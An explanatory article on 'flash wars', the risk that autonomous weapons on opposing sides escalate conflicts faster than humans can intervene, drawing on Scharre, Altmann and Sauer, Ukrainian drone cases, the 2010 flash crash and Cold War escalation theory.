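# Flash wars: escalation risks from warfare at machine speed

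## What a flash war is and where the idea came from

A flash war is a war, or a sharp escalation of one, caused by autonomous military systems on opposing sides reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly a tenth within minutes. No flash war has happened yet. The term is a warning from defence analysts who expected armed forces to hand more of the decision to shoot over to software and asked what would happen when two such forces met.

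### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon has used nearly the same wording since a 2012 directive. A homing missile steers itself but does not qualify, because a person chose the radar or ship it attacks. A weapon that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored description does qualify, even though people wrote the description. An autonomous weapon does not have to be sophisticated. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) points out that a household thermostat runs fully autonomously whenever its owner is out.

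Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon before moving to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He sorts weapons by what a person can still do after the machine has started. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each attack. One example is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds heading for US bases. Radars find and track the round, software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as off limits, and a soldier presses a button to authorise the shot. With a person on the loop, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. By 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with such a mode, such as the Patriot air-defence system, for use when too many missiles arrive at once. With people out of the loop, nobody can watch the weapon and stop it in time. Scharre's example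 is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area and dives on the radars it detects.

These categories are less distinct than they seem, because a person is on the loop only if they have time to intervene. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand that something has gone wrong does not control a weapon that fires every second. Scharre compares such a supervisor to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed, for whom the steering wheel is "merely the illusion of control". He therefore assesses a weapon by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before a person corrects it. That depends on its explosive load, rate of fire, ammunition and range, and above all on how long the correction takes. It also depends on how many identical weapons are operating, since they probably all share the same software flaws.

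A weapon can even change category in flight. Its designers must decide beforehand what it will do if an enemy jams its radio link. A "fail-safe" vehicle will attack only targets that people approved earlier. A "fail-dangerous" one may also shoot back to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one keeps finding new targets on its own.

Armed forces usually explain why they want speed with the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, a model that goes back to the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. For example, a pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a response and carries it out. This changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. Whoever completes it faster leaves the opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Software shortens the orient and decide stages most, since those are where people think, and two automated opponents may complete many cycles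 before a human supervisor on either side completes one.

### How the term arose

CNAS had published a forerunner of the idea, *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, in April 2015, as diplomats met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The piece uses past failures of automated systems to show how such weapons might start a war that nobody expected. It opens with a textbook on fly genetics whose price on Amazon passed $23.6 million in 2011, after two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other for weeks.

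The phrase "flash war" appears in the conclusion of Scharre's 2016 report, most of which concerns accidents with one side's own weapons. Scharre then considers the effect of an adversary, which reactors and airliners do not have. In war, the enemy tries to make the system fail, and neither side shows the other its algorithms. Competition for speed pushes both sides to automate, which quickens the pace further. Unexpected interactions between the two sides' systems, or hacking, could then escalate a conflict beyond human control.

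A more optimistic account of the same trend appeared in July 2017, when the U.S. Naval Institute published an article by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur. They used the word "hyperwar", which, as they note, had earlier described the global reach and many simultaneous theatres of the Second World War. They redefined it as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. They illustrate it with two versions of a story. In the first, a swarm of autonomous craft overwhelms an American destroyer before its crew can react, and the captain orders them to abandon ship. In the second, set in 2027, the destroyer has autonomous defences and survives, and the captain reflects that human decisions had nearly lost the ship. Allen and Husain agree with Scharre about where the pace of war is heading but draw the opposite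 lesson. Their article urges the United States to get there first and hardly considers what happens if the machines on both sides start something that neither government wanted.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist at German universities, describe a severe political crisis in which two opposing swarms are deployed close together. The control software on each side must react to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by firing before it loses the chance. The sign could be false, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. They point out that false alarms of nuclear attack in the Cold War left people between 10 and 30 minutes to check for ballistic missiles and hours for bombers, whereas the swarms would leave no time to check. They add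 that this mechanism does not operate if only one side has autonomous weapons.

In 2018 Scharre brought the phrase to a wider audience. One part of his book *Army of None* (2018) is titled "Flash War" and has chapters on the race for speed and on autonomy in cyberspace. His Foreign Policy article, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), reported that military academics in China had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which the pace of combat exceeds human decision-making. The term is nearly a synonym of hyperwar and describes the pace of a war, not whether anyone wanted it.

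### What a flash war is not

Hyperwar is a way of fighting, while a flash war is a way for fighting to start or spread, and either can occur without the other. In Allen and Husain's story, an enemy decides to attack the destroyer and machines then carry out that decision very quickly, which is hyperwar but not a flash war. A few patrol drones on a disputed border could set off a flash war while the rest of both armies still worked at human pace.

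Not every fast war is a flash war. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours, but the Israeli government had chosen to attack, pilots flew the missions, and the speed came from planning.

An accidental missile launch also differs from a flash war in that it needs only one side and one mistake. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan did not fire back, and the event was over once the missile came down. In a flash war, each reaction provokes the next, and every system may be working as its designers intended. A malfunction could start the exchange, as in Altmann and Sauer's example, but the responses to it turn it into a war.

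Some writers use the term more loosely. Walker and Wiley (2018), two American officers, imagined a "flash war" in May 2024 in which leaders in Washington and Beijing authorise a limited nuclear exchange after less than two hours. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and each believes it is acting in self-defence. People make the final decision, but under time pressure created by machines. Fully autonomous weapons are therefore not the only route to rapid escalation, though this scenario differs from one in which two swarms set each other off.

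### The argument in five steps

The case for taking flash war seriously runs as follows.

1. Competition for speed pushes states to let machines decide on attacks.
2. Opposing systems can drive each other on in ways that nobody can test beforehand.
3. The resulting exchange of actions and reactions outruns human intervention.
4. Leaders treat the result as an attack, or as a reason to strike.
5. No authority can halt both sides.

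Scharre, and separately Altmann and Sauer, had published most of this by 2017, though in a different order. The usual source for step 1 is Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. According to Altmann and Sauer, Work said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only in matters faster than human reaction, such as cyber and electronic warfare, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes a blunter remark from two months later, in which Work asked how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and these turn out to make decisions faster, even if badly. Work was describing a temptation to delegate and had no answer to it. The suspicion that a rival has delegated may be enough to create that temptation.

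Step 2 depends on the fact that enemies do not share their software. An air force can test its own swarm against a model of the other side's, but the model is a guess. Step 3 follows partly from the time human control takes. A signal to a distant operator may take seconds and deliberation takes minutes, and Altmann and Sauer expect that in many situations a force that waited that long would lose its systems. Step 5 is where war differs from finance. Regulators can suspend trading on a stock exchange, but in war, as Scharre puts it, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

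Step 4, the move from a clash between machines to a war, has received the least attention. Scharre goes from unexpected interactions to conflicts that spiral out of control in a single sentence, and Altmann and Sauer move almost as quickly from colliding swarms to war. A clash that wrecks a hundred drones becomes a war only if a person, with at least a little time to think, decides that it amounts to one or that waiting has become too dangerous. Altmann and Sauer give a reason such a person might choose badly. Swarms could threaten command systems and the forces that carry nuclear weapons, so even an ambiguous clash might frighten a government that feared for its ability to retaliate. That is a reason to expect leaders to be nervous, but it doesn't show that they would strike. The flash war argument depends on whether they would, because steps 1 to 3 alone lead only to an expensive accident.

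### Autonomy in use at the end of 2026

When Altmann and Sauer wrote, they could still describe autonomous weapons as not yet operational. They classed defensive guns and missile batteries as automatic instead, because these sit in fixed places or on ships and fire at incoming objects within tight limits. The war in Ukraine has since made that description outdated, though more slowly than the headlines suggest.

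Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023. This software locks onto a target for the last stretch of the flight, after a human pilot has picked it. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, published a study of the two sides' efforts titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By October 2026, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, and Russia was also deploying AI-enabled drones. These drones vary in how much they decide without a human, and manufacturers have reasons to use the word "autonomous" freely.

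One report of drones hunting people without human control in Ukraine rests on thin evidence. According to the account, which appeared in June 2026, ten drones in a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the decision. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) traces the claim to a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

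The evidence is better for Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station there and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the case for The New York Times from interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and, once close, select its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It exploded when it hit a wall on the way.

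Meduza (2026), summarising the Times report, lists the investigators' reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. In the wreckage of drones of this type, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, commercial minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it navigated by and the code for the objects it had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the modules from photographs, but those show two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The claim that nobody was steering therefore depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, although the missing antennas and radio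 silence fit it well.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians by anyone. The drone meets the usual definition of such a weapon, though a person picked the gas station and the drone picked only what to hit there, a much narrower choice than a Harpy makes. Nobody could watch the drone or call it back, so people were out of the loop. But the deaths seem to have happened because the drone failed to navigate around a building, not because it chose the wrong target.

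More such weapons are being developed. Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. In *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, told NV that Russia would eventually automate the Shahed, the long-range attack drone it launches at Ukrainian cities. American policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised its directive in 2023 and has left it vague. According to Moffett, American forces use an AI system called Maven Smart System to help generate more than 1,000 targets a day, which people then approve.

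The Zaporizhzhia case bears only on step 1 of the five-step argument. Russia has evidently been willing to let a machine make the final choice, but nothing on the Ukrainian side reacted to the drone at machine speed, and the drone was not reacting to anyone. Even the support for step 1 is awkward, because speed does not seem to have been the motive. Drone pilots have become prime targets in this war, as Kramer notes, and a drone without a pilot or a radio link exposes no one and has no link to jam. In 2016 Scharre distinguished two pressures towards autonomy. The need for speed pushes defensive systems towards supervised autonomy, while the loss of communications pushes attacking systems towards full autonomy. The second pressure does not make machines react faster to each other, as the first does, but it removes the person who might have stopped them.

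## The 2010 stock market crash and how far the comparison holds

The 2010 flash crash is the best evidence from outside the military that a flash war could happen. The trading programs involved belonged to rival firms, and nobody planned the outcome. The futures exchange also recorded every trade, so economists could later reconstruct the crash second by second.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

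The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000, and all traded on one electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash, and their staff published a joint report on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

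Markets were already nervous that day, mostly because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, though Scharre notes that a sale of this size would normally have taken several hours.

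At first other traders absorbed the selling. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Others bought the cheaper futures and sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market. The program's volume rule then created a loop. As *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes it, the first sales raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders were also passing contracts among themselves, which raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. Regulators found that in one 14-second stretch these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

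By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard acts when a chain of pending orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, at that time six index points either way. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market reopened with an auction, after which the price steadied and soon began to rise.

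Shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were nearly back to where they had started. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### What caused it

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 accounts that traded most often while keeping their holdings small. On the three days before the crash, this group made about a third of all trades by volume. It never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so it could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. They found that the second-by-second link between the group's trading and price movements barely changed while the price was falling, though slower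 intermediaries did change their behaviour. Just before the pause, the group sold about 2,000 contracts it had built up, and the price fell sharply at the same moment, but these firms always got rid of their holdings quickly.

In the 2011 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version is more careful about cause and effect, because trading and prices affect each other. On either account, the market could collapse without the fast programs malfunctioning or even behaving unusually.

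Some explanations differ from the regulators' account. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with using algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means exploiting the predictable reactions of other people's software. The CFTC's head of enforcement called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that day. Chilton believed there was "no one culprit", and Scharre also thinks that several factors combined. *Preventing a flash war*, by Brown, Gould and Hamilton, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, overstates the official findings in saying that high-frequency algorithms were the crash's "primary drivers". The joint report traces the crash to the mutual fund's sale.

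The 2010 crash was not the only event of its kind. In an article for the LSE Business Review, Kirilenko and his co-authors point to the sudden "flash rally" in the market for US government bonds on 15 October 2014.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight's automated system sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. According to the SEC's announcement of the charges, a known coding defect prevented the system from recognising when it had filled an order, so it kept trying to fill it.

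Knight had chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the SEC found that nobody acted on them that day. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had not connected it to the system that sent the orders, so it could not stop them. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC fined it $12 million (Los Angeles Times, 2013, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*).

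Knight's system malfunctioned on its own, not in reaction to a rival program or anyone else. The military equivalent would be a weapon that keeps firing at the wrong target until its crew can stop it. Knight's staff spent three quarters of an hour trying to work out what was wrong while the orders kept going out. People can be too slow to stop a machine even when it has no opponent and they can see that it is malfunctioning.

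### How exchanges halt trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. These rules stop all trading when prices fall by a set percentage. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010, because the market fell 9% and the threshold was 10%. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) permanently adopted lower thresholds that had been on trial since 2012.

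Under these rules, trading stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, according to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). Each of these halts can happen only once a day and not after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. After a 15-minute halt, auctions set new opening prices. The exchange cancels any options trades made after a halt has begun. Some member firms must join an industry-wide test at least once a year, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one for 11 April 2026.

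Individual shares have their own price limits. In an example from NYSE (2015), a major share priced above $3 could move up to 5% during most of the day and up to 10% near the open and close. Scharre reports that these limits halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

It is less clear that halts calm a market. The market-wide circuit breaker first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, for 30 minutes, and prices then fell again to the next threshold. The current rules stopped the market four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time but had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through late. The NYSE concluded that the halts had reduced volatility. The SEC found the evidence "not conclusive", though it saw no sign of harm.

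Shorter pauses can disrupt the automated trading they are meant to restrain. In December 2018 the CME paused trading in its stock index futures several times for ten seconds. According to investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago mercantile Exchnage on the ES drop*, the exchange accepted orders with a stated price limit during the pauses but rejected orders to trade immediately, so parts of some large automated orders failed. The CME thought prices would have moved even more without the pauses. Stock index futures cannot fall more than 7% overnight. NBC Miami reported that futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly reached that limit during a sell-off in 2025.

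### Where markets resemble combat

Trading firms have a measurable reason to be fast. In the data of Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders normally did about 34% of the buying that accepted existing sell offers, but about 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. They bought just before slower traders could raise their prices. Traders who are even slightly slower sell too cheaply, so they have a reason to automate too. This supports step 1 of the argument, the competition for speed, as long as a small lead also brings a large reward in war, which the trading data cannot show.

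The crash gives stronger support to step 2, that opposing systems can drive each other on in ways nobody can test beforehand. Rival firms keep their algorithms secret, as rival armies do. In other respects the market was easier to predict than a battlefield would be. Every E-mini trader could see every completed trade and the orders waiting at ten price levels on either side of the last one. The traders all followed the same rules and had traded with each other every day for years. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that if a crash can happen under those conditions, a flash war could develop even faster. Their argument is a reasonable case that a flash war could come as a surprise, but a weaker case that one is likely, since thousands of programs interact in a market all day, while opposing weapons may hardly ever meet before a crisis.

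The feedback in the crash also worked differently from military escalation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a feedback loop as one in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen its behaviour. It lists military conflicts among the possible results and treats speed as the distinguishing feature of flash crashes. But the mutual fund's program was responding to trading volume, which its own sales had raised, rather than retaliating against anyone, and the price collapsed largely because there were too few buyers. A crash gets worse when traders withdraw from the market, whereas a firefight ends when both sides withdraw. The flash crash shows that automated rivals can produce a result none of them intended, but it doesn't show that machines shooting at each other will escalate.

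The timing gives mixed evidence for step 3, that the exchange outruns human intervention. The final collapse took seconds, and software stopped it. The sale lasted about 20 minutes, long enough for someone at the fund to call it off. Weapons also take time to travel, whereas trading orders arrive in milliseconds. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 50 kilometres. The comparison therefore fits best where weapons are already within range of each other, as in Altmann and Sauer's two swarms, or where nothing has to travel, as in cyberattacks.

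### Where the comparison fails

A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini because all its trading took place on one platform. Shares traded on many platforms, and their extreme prices lasted longer even though the same regulators oversaw them all. War is more like the share market, and it has no regulator. Traders accept an exchange's power to halt them, and a halt does each of them little harm because it binds everyone. An army whose weapons paused while the enemy's kept firing could lose them. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise that circuit breakers depend on central control, and propose treaties that would build automatic pauses into military AI. They also concede that an aggressor could gain by keeping the fighting just below the level that triggers a pause. The market had an authority that could halt everyone, so the crash shows only how useful such an authority can be. It does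 not directly support step 5, that no authority can halt both sides in a war.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone. Falling prices attract buyers who think the company is worth as much as before. Combat has limits too, such as ammunition running out, but damage to one side gives nobody a reason to reverse it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases its warning about flash war on the difference between the market's quick recovery and the harm from a war, which could be catastrophic.

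The comparison is least useful for step 4, where leaders treat a clash between machines as an attack or as a reason to strike. Investors who dismissed the fall on 6 May could buy cheaply and profit within half an hour, but a government that dismisses a real attack as a malfunction may lose the forces it needs to respond. Governments also have a strong reason to wait, because retaliating by mistake may start a war, whereas an investor who sells in a panic loses only money. Trading records cannot show which of these fears would influence leaders more.

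## Unwanted escalation and crisis stability

In step 4 of the argument, escalation occurs because leaders treat a clash between machines as an attack or as a reason to strike. Strategists studied escalation throughout the Cold War. They worried most that crises and limited wars might turn into nuclear wars, including in ways that neither Washington nor Moscow wanted. They weren't thinking about autonomous weapons, but their work describes how a small clash becomes a large one.

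### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides may not recognise the same thresholds. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. A commander who sends autonomous drones because the radio link is poor could also escalate a conflict unintentionally, if the enemy regards letting a machine choose its targets as crossing a threshold.

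The study divides escalation into three kinds. In deliberate escalation, a combatant knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple the British economy. A state may also escalate deliberately to send a signal, as the United States did from 1965, when it bombed North Vietnam more and more heavily to suggest that worse would follow.

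Inadvertent escalation happens when a combatant deliberately does something without realising that it crosses an adversary's line. In 1950 American-led United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and China entered the war against them. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and did not realise that the message had failed. For decades historians thought that the advance towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, which the UN forces had crossed much earlier.

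In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the act. A crew may bomb the wrong place, or troops may misunderstand or ignore their orders. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The British chose to raid Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter an enemy from escalating deliberately, but an enemy who doesn't know that it is escalating needs to be told where the line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear rules about when to fire. These remedies can conflict, because forces kept ready to deter an attack have more chances to start one by mistake.

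### Kahn's ladder, Schelling's gamble and Posen's warning

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, drew one with 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965), and more than half of them involved some use of nuclear weapons. Morgan and colleagues think the picture misleads if taken too seriously. Nobody can say whether the first poison gas attack on soldiers is a higher rung than the first ordinary bombing of a city. The ladder also implies that escalation takes effort, since "you cannot fall up a ladder", but wars can grow by mistake and are usually easier to widen than to shrink. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of a person crossing a steep mountainside with all-out war at the bottom.

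The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a government might deliberately risk escalation it can't fully control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because it would also destroy itself. But it can credibly risk one by taking a step after which events might get out of hand, such as sending warships to confront a blockade. Both sides then share the risk, and the side less able to bear it gives way. Strategists call this brinkmanship.

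Sending autonomous weapons into a crisis could be a gamble of the kind Schelling described, because the leaders who sent them could not guarantee what would happen next. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that leaders who think automation is unpredictable may avoid brinkmanship altogether, whereas leaders who think it safer than it is may take risks they do not understand. The second possibility is more troubling, because such a gamble works as a way of bargaining only if both sides have a fair idea of the odds.

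In the 1980s, the American political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could turn nuclear without either side deliberately taking that risk. NATO would naturally attack Soviet air-defence radars so that its aircraft could get through, and Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic because they were enemy submarines. To Moscow, these routine operations could look like preparations for a nuclear first strike, since they would weaken both its early warning and its ability to retaliate. Soviet leaders might then use nuclear weapons while they still could. The danger was also hard to discuss, because Soviet leaders could hardly announce their own weakness, even if an American scholar could publish a warning about it.

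Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe how autonomous weapons could set off Posen's sequence without a commander choosing the targets. An autonomous weapon might hit a regional command post that also relays orders to nuclear forces. Autonomous software for attacking or defending computer networks might stray into an enemy's nuclear systems. An outsider could also deliberately cause the same result by hacking one side's weapon and turning it on the other. When a third party starts or widens a conflict between two others, it is called catalytic escalation.

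### Three invented incidents

Suppose an eastern navy and a western navy patrol the same strait with autonomous vessels. The software on an eastern drone boat mistakes a western supply ship for a practice target and sinks it. Nobody on the eastern side wanted this, so it is accidental escalation. Better testing or a rule that kept the boat's weapons locked outside the practice range might have prevented it.

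In another scenario, the western navy sends a swarm of underwater drones to map the seabed. The eastern navy's nuclear missile submarines are hiding nearby, and its government mistakes the mapping for a hunt for them. This is inadvertent escalation, a small version of Posen's case, because the western navy sent the drones on purpose but did not know about the submarines. If the eastern government then orders its forces to destroy the swarm, that escalation is deliberate.

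The remaining incident is harder to classify. The western patrol boats have instructions to follow any vessel that comes within two kilometres and track it with radar. The eastern boats have instructions to fire on any vessel that tracks them with radar for more than five seconds. Two boats meet, and the eastern one fires. The western one fires back, each calls in others nearby, and a minute later 40 boats are sinking.

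The incident looks more like inadvertent escalation than an accident such as a raid on the wrong city, because no equipment failed and no crew misread an order. Officers on both sides wrote their instructions deliberately and did not foresee the result. But neither instruction crossed a threshold for either side by itself. The battle came from the combination, and nobody had seen both instructions. Morgan and colleagues allow for such mixtures. They describe their categories as "ideal types" and mention policies that escalate nothing directly but make escalatory accidents more likely.

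Their account of July 1914 closely resembles this incident. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted to keep Britain out of the war, yet ordered the army to carry out a mobilisation plan he did not fully understand. The plan required troops to enter Belgium and seize the railway centre at Liège, which would bring in Britain because it had promised to defend Belgium. Planners had fixed this step in advance, and it defeated his policy. However, German officers knew about Liège and could have told him. In the strait, no one could have warned either government, because each side kept its instructions secret, and publishing them would have shown the enemy how to provoke or evade the boats.

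### Crisis stability and the first strike

Whether governments would go to war over 40 lost boats depends partly on what they expect to lose by waiting. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems close. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, applied the idea to nuclear forces in 1985. In a passage that Altmann and Sauer quote, it called weapons destabilising if they added significant incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly to attack quickly, before leaders had time to gather reliable information and weigh their options.

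Arms race stability concerns the slower competition to build weapons. It is low when each side's new weapons lead the other to deploy more. Arms race stability and crisis stability can affect each other. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers put several warheads on each missile. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, but an enemy could also destroy all its warheads at once, so both sides had more to gain by firing first.

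Schelling called the danger in such a situation the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and because he knows the other has the same fear.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the advantage of going first. Let *S*₁ be what a government loses if it strikes first, including the war that follows, and *S*₂ what it loses if the enemy strikes first. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will attack. If the government waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Waiting therefore costs *p* × *S*₂ on average, and striking first is cheaper whenever

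*p* > *S*₁ / *S*₂.

If *S*₂ is 100 and *S*₁ is 60, the government should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If a new weapon lowers *S*₁ to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30% would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

Suppose both governments face these numbers and neither wants a war. The second government cannot be sure how nervous the first one is. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the first is nervous enough to strike, its own *p* is at least 25%. That alone doesn't justify striking if the threshold is 60%, but it does if the threshold is 20%. The first government can do the same calculation, which gives it more reason to be nervous. War can then start because each government fears that the other is afraid enough to strike.

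This cycle breaks when a state has a second-strike capability, meaning its nuclear forces can survive an attack and hit back. Striking first against such a state is almost as bad as being struck. If *S*₁ is 95, a government would have to be 95% sure of an attack before striking made sense. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called a balance stable only when neither side can, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

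The calculation simplifies a great deal. It assumes leaders care only about average losses, whereas many would accept some risk of a later war to avoid a certain one now. The MIT Center for International Studies observes in *Wars Are Not Accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare. But the formula may describe autonomous weapons better than it describes governments, because their designers have to decide in advance how strong the signs of an attack must be before the weapon fires.

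That decision matters most when an alarm is false. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. If the chance of an attack was 0.5% before the alarm, the alarm raises it only to about 33%, because false alarms still outnumber real ones by two to one. A weapon set to fire at 20% would shoot, while one set to fire at 60% would not. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also detected an attack, the chance would rise to about 98%. If it detected nothing, the chance would fall back to 0.5%. Autonomous weapons at close range may not have time for a second reading.

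### Do swarms favour the side that moves first?

Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons give states a stronger incentive to attack first, even by surprise, for three reasons. Uncrewed systems keep soldiers out of danger, so an attack carries less political risk, especially in a democracy. The weapons can be cheap and disposable. And a swarm is hard to defend against, because it attacks from many directions at once and keeps working after losing some members. Their example is the Pentagon's October 2016 test of 103 Perdix micro-drones. Fighter jets had released such drones in flight, so a larger aircraft can carry small weapons most of the way to a target.

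They concede that none of the three would be radically new by itself and that a cheap weapon is not necessarily likelier to be used. In the calculation, lower casualties and lower costs reduce *S*₁, the loss from striking first, while the difficulty of defence raises *S*₂, the loss from being struck, and both changes lower the threshold for striking first.

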